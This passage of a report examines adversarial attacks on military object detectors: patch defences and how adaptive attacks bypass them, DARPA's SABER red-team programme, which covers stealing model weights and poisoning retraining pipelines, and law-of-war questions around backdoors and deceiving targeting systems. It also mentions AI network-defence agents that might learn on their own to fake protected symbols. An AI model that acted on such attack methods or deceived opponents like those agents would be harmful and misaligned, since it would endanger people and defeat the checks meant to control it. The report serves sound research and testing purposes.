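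With 36 mask positions, there are 36 pictures with one mask and 630 with two, so the model runs 666 times. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested this on German road signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. The original method certified 1.7% of the images with one model and 4.8% with another, because the models had not been trained on masked signs and mislabelled them. Training on masked pictures raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Under an actual patch attack, the defended models got 80.9% and 85.7% right. The certified figures are lower because they count only the images that no patch of that size could make the model mislabel. The test used 2,000 images and only digital patches.

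Masking might work against a patch on a car. Woo and Lee give the size of the printed roof pattern as about 1.2 by 0.8 m, roughly an eighth of a typical car seen from above. A mask could hide the pattern and leave the bonnet and boot in view, if the image has enough pixels to show them. Masking can't work against camouflage or stripes that cover the whole vehicle, because a mask large enough to hide the paint would also hide the vehicle.

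Detectors are harder to protect with certified methods than models that label a whole image, because a picture can contain many objects. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested two certified methods on photographs of people. With one patch in the scene, an undefended YOLOv3 had an average precision of 32%. The better certified method, ObjectSeeker, raised it to 69%, but the best uncertified defence reached 87%. ObjectSeeker also needs to know the number and size of the patches in advance, and the computation it requires grows steeply with each additional patch. However, the comparison favours the uncertified methods because the attack was not aimed at any of the defences, and the certified methods would have kept their guarantee if it had been.

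### Finding and removing patches

Most patch defences for detectors do not guarantee protection. They look for the patch, blank it out or smooth it over, and pass the cleaned picture to the detector. Zheng and colleagues compared nine of them on 11 detectors and 13 kinds of attack, using pictures of people with patches pasted on. Without a defence, average precision was about 31%. The three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, each raised it to about 76%. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a drone, while NutNet was among the fastest.

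The defences helped much less against patches designed to look like natural images. Against one such patch, the undefended detectors scored 73%, and the best defence raised that by only 10 points. Natural-looking patches are therefore harder to remove but do less damage.

Most of the defences still worked in a smaller test with printed patches and a phone camera at distances of up to 9 m. PAD did worse than it had on edited pictures because it sometimes mistook the person for the patch and removed both.

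None of these tests used aerial or military images. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) comes closest, testing PAD and NAPGuard on high-resolution road scenes containing small pedestrians. PAD often missed the patch or found only a corner of it, and sometimes blanked out buildings in the background instead. NAPGuard's accuracy at finding patches dropped sharply. The paper was written to present a stronger attack, so the researchers had no reason to tune the defences. Still, vehicles in aerial film are small too, and a defence that an army bought because it worked on pedestrian photographs could easily fail on them.

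GARD has contributed mainly test material to this evidence. Its APRICOT dataset has 1,011 images of 60 kinds of patch, whereas Zheng and colleagues' set has 94,000 images of 94 kinds. APRICOT uses physical patches, which makes it smaller but more realistic. Intel's *Security in AI* describes simulation toolkits from the programme for testing models before deployment but reports no results.

The choice of detector may protect an army as much as an added defence. In the trials of whole-car camouflage, the larger detectors DINO and GLIP lost much less average precision than YOLOv3, but the researchers had designed the camouflage to fool YOLOv3. Camouflage designed to fool DINO would probably reduce its precision more.

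### Why published defences failed

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and searches for a pattern that both fools the detector and gets past the filter. Zheng and colleagues found that such attacks got past many of the patch defences they compared. SAC, the fastest of these, was easy to bypass.

Defences against small changes to every pixel have done even worse. An early copy of the RobustBench ranking, with entries up to 2020, lists four published defences that correctly labelled 89% to 94% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures but only 0% to 1.35% of attacked ones.

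Defences that are later broken have usually blocked the search for harmful changes to an image without removing those changes. An attack calculates which direction of change lowers the model's score for the correct answer. If a defence makes the score flat or jagged around each image, the calculation gives useless results, the attack fails, and the developers conclude that the model is robust. Other researchers then find the harmful changes by using a smoother approximation of the model or by trial and error. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) counted these changes and found that most of the broken defences had not reduced their number at all.

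Random behaviour can mislead testers in the same way. If a defence adds noise or picks a random filter each time, a pattern that works in one run may fail in the next, but an attacker can average over many runs to find one that usually works. According to Huang and colleagues, attackers have broken defences of this kind so often that RobustBench excludes them. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a randomised model without adversarial training, which would beat the best ranked model. Given that record, the result calls for caution. The attack did average over 20 runs, but the developers tested the model themselves, and outside tests have often produced lower figures for earlier claims of this kind.

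The same caution applies to PAD, which largely survived the adaptive attacks. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its large, complex model, which makes the attacker's calculation difficult. Difficulty for one attack method had misled earlier developers, so a better attack might still get past PAD.

Testing a defence properly takes skill and time, because each adaptive attack has to be designed for a particular defence. The people best placed to do this are often the ones who hope the defence will hold. In war, a breakable defence can still be useful while the opponent doesn't know about it, but an opponent who captures a drone carrying it can study it at leisure. Certified defences don't have this weakness, because their guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about them.

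### Comparing frames and the parts of a scene

Repeated frames give a detector more chances to find a vehicle, but the gain depends on how the results are combined. Suppose that in each frame a detector finds a plain truck 80% of the time, finds a truck with a computed pattern 10% of the time, and falsely reports a truck at a given empty spot 2% of the time. The table shows the result over 20 frames, assuming that errors in different frames are independent. Real errors tend to repeat from frame to frame, so real gains would be smaller.

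| Rule for reporting a truck | Plain truck reported | Patterned truck reported | Empty spot reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected in at least 1 frame | nearly 100% | 88% | 33% |
| Detected in at least 3 frames | nearly 100% | 32% | 0.7% |
| Detected in at least 10 frames | 99.9% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% |

A strict rule that discards occasional detections removes false alarms but also helps whoever is hiding. Software designed to catch deception would have to treat those detections as a reason to look again. This check is as useful against stripes as against a computed pattern because it does not depend on why the detector missed a truck, but it does not help if the truck stays hidden in every frame. Attackers have also begun to target the tracking of objects between frames. Woo and Lee cite work by Long and colleagues on printed patches that disrupt both tracking and detection.

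Software or an analyst might also find a hidden vehicle from the surrounding scene, for example from a gap in a moving column or tyre tracks that end at nothing. Intel's team in GARD set out to use this kind of coherence in a scene. But Shaya's radar models had already learned to rely on the background, which caused errors in new places. An opponent can also stage a scene, for instance by putting decoys in a convoy that looks normal.

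### Combining sensors

A printed pattern that fools an ordinary camera may not affect a radar or heat-sensing image. How much a second sensor helps depends on whether the system reports objects found by either sensor or only those found by both. Suppose a search covers 100,000 objects. A camera model finds 90% of launchers, a radar model finds 70%, and each mistakes 0.1% of other objects for launchers. A printed pattern cuts the camera model's detection rate to 20%. An inflatable decoy fools the camera model 90% of the time and the radar model 5% of the time. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the results are as follows.

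| Rule | Launchers found | Launchers found with the pattern | Decoys reported | Other false detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 90% | 20% | 90% | about 100 |
| Either sensor | 97% | 76% | 90.5% | about 200 |
| Both sensors | 63% | 14% | 4.5% | fewer than 1 |

If the system accepts a detection from either sensor, the pattern largely fails, but the system counts the decoys as real targets and makes twice as many other false detections. If it requires both sensors to detect a target, it rejects the decoys, but the pattern becomes more effective than it was against the camera alone. Paint would give the same results as a computed pattern if it lowered the share of targets the camera model detects by as much. An opponent could respond, at a higher cost, with a net that also blocks heat and radar or a decoy with a radar reflector.

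A second ordinary camera may also help a little against computed patterns. Woo and Lee cite a finding by Wei and colleagues that differences between cameras strongly affect how reliably a printed patch works. Stripes do not depend on fine detail, so a change of camera should affect them much less.

### Wider training data, retraining and human review

Training on more varied examples helps against similar attacks and sometimes against others, but the benefit for a new pattern is hard to predict. Zheng and colleagues retrained three patch-finding defences on their larger collection, which raised average precision by a mean of 15 points. Against one patch design left out of the training images, the defence SAC improved from 4% to 71%, but Adyolo improved only from 18% to 22%.

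Training a detector on vehicles in many colours and designs can make it harder to fool with paint, but raises the risk that it marks civilian lorries as military. Adding training data can also worsen results in other conditions. When Liezenga and colleagues added drone footage, results improved from the air but worsened from the ground. Quick retraining shortens the time for which a new paint scheme works. It should also weaken a pattern computed to fool the old model, but an attacker who obtains the new model can compute another.

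Human reviewers can usually recognise a vehicle under a conspicuous pattern, but they rarely look where the detector has reported nothing. A defence that locates patches could therefore be useful even when it fails to restore the detection. Zheng and colleagues judge defences by whether the detector finds the object again, and on that measure NutNet did better than NAPGuard, which was the best at locating patches. An intelligence analyst might still prefer NAPGuard, because a box around a computed pattern in a field is a sign that someone is hiding something there.

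Attacked CIFAR-10 pictures measuring 32 by 32 pixels also misled people, and a vehicle filmed from a distance may fill no more than that. An analyst with so few pixels may need a closer image before trusting either the detector or their own judgment.

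## Red-team tests of military systems

A commander about to send out a drone needs to know whether an opponent could make it fail its mission, given the time, money and knowledge the opponent is likely to have. Robust accuracy measured in a laboratory does not show this. An AI red team can look for the answer by playing the opponent and attacking the complete system outdoors. In March 2025 DARPA invited bids for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme to build such a team.

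### What a laboratory score leaves out

DARPA's call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), gave two reasons why published attacks may be misleading. Researchers usually start with the model's weights, and they control exactly what the model receives. An opponent in a war has to obtain the weights or do without them, and put a pattern in front of a moving camera in whatever light and weather there is.

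A pattern that usually fools a detector in the laboratory may rarely work in the field. Suppose a pattern succeeds in 90% of laboratory pictures. Suppose also that, in the field, the opponent gets a good enough copy of the model half the time, places the pattern before the drone arrives half the time, and has suitable light and viewing angles half the time. In 40% of cases, both the drone's second sensor and its operator miss the vehicle. If these steps are independent, the attack succeeds in 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 of cases, or 4.5%.

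Laboratory scores can also make a system look safer than it is. A model that resists printed patterns may still fail when someone tampers with its next batch of training images or blinds its camera. DARPA described earlier research as giving an upper bound on how well attacks work, but the bound applies only to the kinds of attack the researchers tried.

In 2023, the National Academies had reached a similar view of the Air Force's position. They found that benchmark datasets were inadequate for simulating operational attacks, that defences prepared for known attacks did not work against new ones, and that little was known about how attacks affect people and AI working together. They also noted that targeting and surveillance need different balances between precision and recall, which no single robustness figure can reflect.

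DARPA concludes on its *SABER* programme page that the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown" because nobody has demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings. That seems fair for computed attacks but less convincing for improvised ones, since eight Marines evaded the detector of DARPA's own Squad X programme. DARPA was also inviting bids to fill this gap in knowledge, which gave it some reason to describe the gap as wide.

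Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta make the same complaint about tests of generative AI in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). They argue that red teaming began in the military as a critical thinking exercise, and that AI developers have narrowed it to finding flaws in individual models.

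### Four routes of attack

SABER's red team is to combine four routes, which DARPA abbreviates as PACE.

| Route | What the red team interferes with | Example of a use that DARPA had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The scene in front of the sensors | A printed pattern on a material that doesn't glare |
| Adversarial AI | The model's weaknesses as a trained model | Computing a pattern that survives changes of angle and light |
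| Cyber | Computers and files | Copying a model's weights or altering stored training images |
| Electronic warfare | Sensors and data links | Emissions that subtly distort what a sensor records |

A red team can combine these routes. If an intruder copies the weights, the team can compute a pattern with full knowledge of the model, and better printing may preserve more of the pattern's effect. DARPA calls such a sequence an "AI kill chain". Bastian's slides for bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), mark eight points at which someone could attack a drone's AI, from the collection of its training images to the data it receives in flight. Trials of adversarial patches cover part of one of these points.

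In SABER, an attack counts only if it works through the AI. The team may break into a vehicle's computer to change the model's weights so that the vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly. The rule separates weaknesses that come with AI from those of any computerised vehicle, which the Pentagon already tests for. A vehicle could therefore do well in SABER and still be easy to defeat. The National Academies warned that ordinary threats to software and networks frequently outweigh the new ones that AI brings.

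DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team would share its findings with the systems' owners, but that making those systems more robust was outside the programme. When a bidder asked about ways to attack an adversary's AI-enabled drones, DARPA answered that this was "certainly within scope". Unlike GARD, SABER pays for new attacks, so its tools could be used as weapons as well as tests.

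### Access that the red team has to win

DARPA ruled that the red team would get no advance access to the systems: no database passwords, no pre-installed backdoors on the sensors and no model weights. If the team wanted the weights, it would have to steal them, and the time and money this took would count against it.

DARPA later told bidders that the team would receive general information about each system, and perhaps a stand-in to practise on, so the rule is less strict than it sounds. DARPA also planned to compare four levels of access: white box, grey box (partial knowledge), black box and hidden box, a term it used when answering a question about having no access to the model at all.

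Comparing these levels could be one of the programme's most useful results, because it would show how much protection secrecy gives. Suppose a drone completes 80% of its missions when undisturbed, 75% against a red team that knows nothing about its model and 30% against one that has the weights. Most of the danger then comes from the weights leaking, so the owner should spend money on guarding them and on making them hard to extract from captured drones. If the drone completes only 35% of its missions against the team that knows nothing, secrecy gives little protection and the drone needs a better model or another sensor.

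The exercises include a working system for retraining the models, so the red team can try to insert tampered images into it. DARPA gave no guarantee that the owners would train on those images, and an opponent in a war would face the same uncertainty.

### Exercises with a vehicle and a drone

DARPA planned two nine-month exercises on systems that the armed forces could field within one to three years. A "blue team" of separate contractors provides the systems. The SABER contractors supply the attack tools, another contractor combines them into one kit, and a government team carries out the attacks.

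| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Small drone with rotors |
| Task | Drive across country to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| What the red team tries to lower | Average speed | Share of missions completed |
| Likely sensors | Ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar, laser ranging | Ordinary camera, perhaps also thermal |
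| Months of the programme | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

Bastian's slides describe the vehicle's paths as predictable, so the red team may be able to guess where to place something to fool it. The drone can approach from any direction, and may never see a pattern that works only from overhead at the right angle. But the vehicle's several sensors can be checked against one another, which isn't possible on a drone with a single camera. DARPA said that the team would have to consider effects on more than one sensor.

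The blue team is adding AI so that the drone can finish its mission when jamming cuts its link to the pilot, as drones with terminal guidance do in Ukraine. The red team will test whether an opponent who can no longer stop the drone by jamming could mislead the AI instead. A person will supervise both systems and can intervene, so the tests should also reveal some of the effects on people that the National Academies found nobody understood.

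One bidder assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, a DARPA programme for fast driving across rough terrain, but the agency's answer did not confirm this. According to DARPA, RACER has since ended with an eighth experiment at Fort Irwin in California.

Each exercise has four experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months, and each experiment lasts at least a week. A week may not allow enough flights to show whether an attack works. For example, 16 of 20 undisturbed flights might succeed, compared with 12 of 20 under attack. If the attack had no effect and the true success rate was 70% throughout, a gap of four or more flights in either direction would still appear by chance more than one time in five. An effect on the vehicle's average speed may be easier to measure, because every run gives a number instead of a success or a failure. But average speed misses some failures,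 such as when a vehicle keeps up a good speed until it drives into a ditch.

### What the score rewards

DARPA condensed each attack into one figure, the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric:

score = 1 ÷ (*w*ₚ*P* + *w*ₜ*T* + *w*꜀*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so 1 means the attack had no effect. *T* and *C* are the time and money needed to prepare and deliver the attack, as fractions of a maximum that DARPA will fix after the first experiment. The weights *w* add up to 1. The team uses only existing tools in that first experiment to set a baseline. The goals are scores 10%, 20% and 40% above the baseline in months three, six and nine.

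For example, with equal weights, a baseline attack that leaves 80% of performance and uses half the maximum time and cost scores 1 ÷ (1.8 ÷ 3), or 1.67. If the team then halves the remaining performance to 40% with the same time and cost, the score rises 29% to 1 ÷ (1.4 ÷ 3), or 2.14. That meets the goal for month six but not the one for month nine. To achieve a 40% rise without changing time or cost, the team would have to cut performance to about 29%.

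There are easier ways to raise the score. The table compares five hypothetical attacks, first with performance, time and cost weighted equally, and then with performance weighted 0.8 and time and cost 0.1 each.

| Attack | *P* | *T* | *C* | Score, equal weights | Score, mostly performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.35 |
| Twice as damaging | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.14 | 2.38 |
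| No more damaging, half the time and cost | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.31 | 1.45 |
| Stops the vehicle, maximum time and cost | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 5.00 |
| Does nothing, almost free and immediate | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.73 | 1.23 |

With equal weights, the useless attack scores highest and the one that stops the vehicle scores lowest. The weight on performance has to exceed one half for an extremely expensive attack that always works to beat a free one that never does. DARPA's call for bids left the weights open and allowed them to differ between the exercises, so the score may well turn out sensible. But a percentage published without its weights would mean very little.

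Time and cost matter because an opponent can repeat a cheap attack on hundreds of vehicles, while one that takes a month to prepare may come too late. DARPA said that it wanted the score to reveal a range of workable trade-offs rather than a single best attack, and Bastian's slides plot the three quantities on separate axes. The separate figures would be more useful to a commander than a combined score because they could show, for example, that a team with two days and a small budget halved the drone's success rate.

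Bastian calls 1 divided by the score a proxy for operational risk, but a low value means high risk, because the value falls as attacks get stronger, faster and cheaper. His slides also list the failure rate as the measure for a drone under attack, to be divided by its normal success rate. Taken literally, this reverses the score, so a team loses points when its attack succeeds. If attacks cut successful missions from 80% to 40%, the ratio rises from 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 to 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. DARPA's call for bids instead divides performance under attack by normal performance, so the ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.5. The exercises will presumably use that version.

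Scores could also rise for a reason other than better tools. SABER's hypothesis is that a red team with the new techniques assesses a system better than one without them. But the team will also know the vehicle far better in month nine than in month one, and some of the improvement will come from that. A second team with the same nine months but only the old tools would separate the two effects, but DARPA's published plan doesn't include one.

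### Contracts and missing results

DARPA received 51 bids, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE030*, a page of federal contract data. Three awards are public:

- Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million on 1 February 2026, according to BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*.
- BAE Systems received $3.9 million on the same day. DARPA agreed to reimburse the company's costs instead of paying a fixed price, because the research was too uncertain to price in advance, as SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records.
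- Kitware, a software company, announced a two-year contract for $4 million on 4 May. Kitware (2026) is developing physical attacks and will take part in field tests, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner.

These awards total about $12.6 million over two years. That excludes the cost of the government team and the test systems, and DARPA may have made other awards. In its announcement, Kitware also promises techniques to protect against attacks, which seems inconsistent with DARPA's statement that it is not interested in defence under SABER. The company may mean that finding weaknesses helps people fix them.

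BAE's contract lasts 24 months, the programme's planned length, and ends on 31 January 2028. If the schedule started with that contract, the first exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, with experiments in June, August, November and February, and the drone exercise runs from March to November 2027. DARPA has not confirmed these dates.

Neither DARPA nor the three companies appear to have published any results. Some of the experiments may not have happened yet, and the results may stay unpublished even after they do. Participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish. GARD, by contrast, released its tools to the public.

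### Other test bodies

SABER is a research programme, and other offices would have to continue its tests after 2028. The Pentagon could model them on its six-stage process for testing ordinary computer security. Testers establish what security a system needs, map the ways an attacker could get in, and look for weaknesses with the developers. In the fourth stage, they attack the system while it is still in development. The last two stages repeat the cooperative search and the attack under operational conditions. According to Bastian, AI security testing in 2025 had only rough versions of the first three stages. He also told bidders that the Pentagon had no test ground where AI red teams could combine physical and digital attacks, and no organisation with proper guidelines for certifying such teams.

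The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, one of SABER's partners, is the natural place for operational tests. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 made it responsible for evaluating whether the autonomous weapons it oversees had met testing standards in realistic conditions, including possible adversary action. The office is still legally required to oversee operational testing, but cuts in May 2025 left it with fewer staff to do so. Bastian also named US Cyber Command, the National Security Agency and the army's office for simulation and training as partners. Any of them might take over the toolkit, but none has publicly committed to doing so.

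The Pentagon's other tools, such as the JATIC collection and the evaluation harness requested in March 2026, mostly test models rather than missions. Unlike a week of driving in the field, these tests are cheap enough to repeat for every new version. It would make sense to use them to reject weak models early and save field tests for the few about to enter service.

The National Academies recommended similar red-team tests for the Air Force in 2023. Red teams would work through two scenarios, one in which the opponent relies on camouflage and deception without breaking into a network, and one in which he breaks in first. Ordinary testing would then check each system against the threats the red teams found. SABER covers both scenarios, but for army vehicles and small drones.

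Two European studies each cover part of what SABER tries to combine. Liezenga and colleagues tested detectors on film of real military vehicles but did not include an attacker. TNO's work on patches for aircraft did, but it targeted a detector rather than a surveillance system with several sensors and an analyst at the end.

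## What the law of war says about deceiving a targeting system

A red team that fools a drone's detector on a test range harms nobody, but in a war the same trick could save a truck crew or cause a missile to hit a bus. Whether the trick is lawful depends on who intended or could foresee which result.

### The rules and whom they bind

The main treaty is the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually called Additional Protocol I. Four of its articles apply to trained detectors, although it was not written with them in mind.

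- Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means leading opponents to believe that the law protects them, or obliges them to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that belief. The Ukrainian Red Cross' *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* gives the example of a soldier who pretends to be wounded and then kills the person who comes to help. The same article permits ruses, such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation.
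- Article 57 sets out precautions in attack. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm. They must call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, a test called proportionality.
- Article 58 sets out precautions for the defender, who must, as far as feasible, keep military objectives and civilians apart and protect civilians from the dangers of military operations.
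- Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

More than 170 states have joined the treaty, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it. Custom, meaning general practice that states accept as law, still binds them. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, a 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) found that custom permits ruses and forbids perfidy in wars between states and in civil wars. The study also treats the precautions required of both sides as custom. Whether custom requires weapons reviews is disputed.

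It is unclear whether the ban on perfidy covers capturing enemy personnel. The US military's law of war manual, quoted in CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, suggests that feigning protected status to capture them may be lawful. The matching crime at the International Criminal Court covers killing and wounding but not capture, according to the Case Matrix Network, which collects material on international crimes.

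The treaty defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. An "evasion attack" in computer science may involve no violence, so it may not be an attack in law.

### Paint that hides a truck

The stripes on Russian trucks are almost certainly a lawful ruse, because the treaty lists camouflage as a ruse and stripes do not suggest that a truck has legal protection. The same holds for a computed pattern that makes a detector miss the truck.

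Such a pattern could arguably be an attack on the drone's owner. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (*International Review of the Red Cross*, 2024), Jonathan Kwik notes that some lawyers count serious harm to an opponent's military capacity as hostile action, even without physical damage. A pattern that blinded a whole fleet of drones might then qualify. Kwik thinks this would make little practical difference, because a drone that misses its target does less violence, so the truck's owner could easily meet an attacker's duties towards civilians.

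Painting the truck to look like a civilian lorry to human observers is harder to defend, because feigning civilian status is one of the treaty's examples of perfidy. Soldiers who use the disguise to approach a checkpoint and kill the guards break Article 37. If the truck only carries shells to a depot, its owner can argue that the disguise did not kill anyone.

Even if the paint is lawful, the drone's owner must still meet the same standard. If the owner retrains the detector to accept trucks of any colour, Article 57 requires the owner to use another feasible way of telling military trucks from civilian ones.

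### A truck that software labels an ambulance

Suppose soldiers cover their truck with a pattern that looks like meaningless blotches to people but that a detector labels "ambulance". A drone programmed to spare ambulances flies past, and the soldiers then kill the drone's crew. If they had painted a red cross on the truck instead, this would clearly be perfidy.

Kwik leans towards the view that nobody can commit perfidy against a machine. He reads the "adversary" in Article 37 as a human being, and says a machine only executes its program. He also sets out the opposing argument that the drone carries out its owner's will. On that argument, people set the drone to spare ambulances because the law obliges them to, so a crew that passes its vehicle off as an ambulance exploits their respect for the law even if no person is watching.

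He finds perfidy easier to argue if an operator cancels a strike because the software reports an ambulance, since the pattern has then deceived a person. The same pattern on the same truck could therefore be perfidious or not depending on whether the opponent had an operator at a screen, which the crew usually can't know.

Intent is also hard to establish. A search for an evasion pattern may be designed only to lower the score for "truck" and produce the label "ambulance" by accident. In *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), a post on Articles of War, a law-of-war blog at West Point, Kwik points out that a crew using such a pattern cannot see the label in the opponent's system, only that the drone did not attack. Intent is easier to establish if the pattern's designers chose a protected label. Investigators who obtained the code could check this, because a search that aims for "ambulance"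 has to reward a high score for that label.

Kwik and Adriaan Wiese warn that AI agents defending computer networks could learn on their own to imitate protected symbols to make an opponent abort an attack, according to the Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025). Nobody would then have the intent that Article 37 requires, unless the people who released the agent knew it might do this.

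Even if a machine can be the victim of perfidy, Article 37 covers only deception that leads to death, injury or capture, so it does not cover a truck that uses the pattern only to escape. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* criticises the current law for failing to stop such abuse of legal protections. Article 38 fills part of the gap by forbidding improper use of the red cross emblem whether or not anyone is hurt, but blotches that only software classifies as an ambulance do not display the emblem. The treaty also protects some signals meant for equipment, such as radio signals that identify medical aircraft, but not printed patterns.

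The best argument for a wider reading is the purpose of the ban. An army that keeps meeting false ambulances may set its drones to ignore the label, and real ambulances would then lose their protection. That danger is the same whether the false ambulance fools a soldier or a program.

### A civilian object that software labels a target

In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90% certainty, even when they turned it round. In a fictional case Kwik based on this, an army hands out such turtles at a village market, and the occupying force's automatic sentry guns shoot dozens of villagers carrying them.

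He concludes that handing out the turtles was itself an attack on civilians, using the other side's guns. A plastic turtle is not violent, but lawyers had already faced the same problem with cyber operations, and many now count an operation as an attack if the people behind it intend or expect it to cause violence. On that reasoning, the army that made the turtles violated the ban on attacking civilians, and those responsible may have committed a war crime.

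Responsibility for the harm is harder to assign when the deceiver wants the missiles to land somewhere else and doesn't care where. Kwik's historical example is the false intelligence that Britain sent to Germany in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The table shows who has the attacker's duties, including the proportionality test, according to Kwik and according to the *Oslo Manual*, a non-binding set of rules that a group of experts published in 2020.

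| What the deceiver intends or foresees | *Oslo Manual* | Kwik |
|---|---|---|
| The system will strike targets of the deceiver's choice | Deceiver | Deceiver |
| The system will strike civilians, as the deceiver intends | Deceiver | Deceiver |
| The system will strike indiscriminately, as the deceiver foresees but does not intend | Apparently the system's owner | Deceiver |
| The deceiver can't foresee where, or whether, violence will result | No separate rule | Usually the system's owner |

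In the disputed third row, the *Oslo Manual* still accepts that the deceiver could be breaching the general duties to take constant care and protect civilians. William Boothby, a writer on weapons law, reaches a similar result with the idea of a "parry". Someone who deflects a blow without choosing where it lands has not taken over the weapon, and so does not become the attacker.

Kwik goes further because people often cannot see these patterns, so even a careful owner may not notice one before the system fires. If only the owner has the attacker's duties, nobody who knows about the danger has to weigh it against the expected civilian harm.

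The argument that foreseeable harm makes a deceiver the attacker is a good one for patterns that fool only software, but it would also turn many ordinary decoys into attacks. An inflatable tank beside a block of flats foreseeably draws fire towards the flats, and a convincing one fools people as well as software. Decoys are nevertheless lawful ruses, limited by the defender's duties under Article 58 and not by the proportionality test. Anyone proposing a rule that covers only AI would have to explain why a printed sheet beside the flats is legally worse than the inflatable tank.

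Whether poisoning a model counts as an attack depends largely on timing. Kwik considers a model that an opponent has poisoned so that it fires too readily, but that its owner will not use until the following month. The poisoner cannot know where the owner will use it or who will be nearby, so it would be unreasonable to expect a proportionality calculation, although the poisoner may still have failed to take constant care. A backdoor is more likely to count as an attack because the person who displays the trigger chooses the moment and the place. On Kwik's approach, training a model to identify buses as launchers should also count as an attack, because the aim is to harm civilians whenever the model is put into use.

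The owner of the deceived system and the side that deceived it can both be at fault for the same deaths, because one side's violation does not release the other from its duties. Kwik limits the owner's responsibility to deceptions it could have foreseen and identified.

Unlawful deception of a targeting system would be difficult to prove. The deceiver can remove the pattern after the strike, and usually only the detector's owner has records of what it reported. The analysis of strikes in Somalia found that outsiders often cannot establish even whether AI was involved. Kwik suggests inferring intent from the technique, because a backdoor that can be triggered on command leaves little doubt about its author's intent.

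### A strike by a force that knew its detector could be fooled

The ICRC has warned publicly that AI systems are particularly vulnerable to failure in adversarial environments, so an army can hardly claim to be unaware of the problem. But knowing that detectors can be fooled does not make every strike that uses one unlawful. The law requires feasible precautions, not perfect weapons, and a commander can argue that tired analysts working without software would have made worse mistakes.

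The defence weakens as the knowledge becomes more specific, for example when a test has shown that a particular model labels buses with a certain marking as launchers, and buses with that marking use the road. Boothby interprets Article 57 as requiring everything feasible to keep a system robust against known interference that would make it strike indiscriminately. Kwik accepts that a commander may rely on the army's weapons review, but not once there are signs in the field that someone has tampered with the system or is trying to deceive it.

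Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, treat adversarial attacks as a reason to keep a human as a "fail-safe". This check should work well against a pattern that fools only software, because a person looking at the picture still sees a bus. It helps much less if the person sees only an icon on a map, or has about a minute for each decision. A force that knows of the weakness and still cuts the time for the check would struggle to show that it did everything feasible to verify its targets.

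Precautions also include the choice of weapon, so an army whose drones lose their radio link could still have taken some, even if no human check was possible in the last seconds. The commander could have used that drone on a stretch of front with no civilians, where its weakness would endanger few people, and a different weapon on a road with buses.

Weapons review under Article 36 should catch some of these problems earlier, but a model with a backdoor can pass an honest review. Kwik considers a state easier to blame if it approved a model trained on data that its developers had collected recklessly. Reviewers may also have little time. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports a September 2026 instruction for Pentagon lawyers to review counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information. Ten days may be enough to read test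 results but is probably too short to run new deception tests, so the review depends on what the developers have already tested.

### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

Because the United States has not joined the treaty, its own policy matters more. The current public text is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon works in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Developers must design AI-enabled weapons to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing, and must include protection against tampering. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get operator input.

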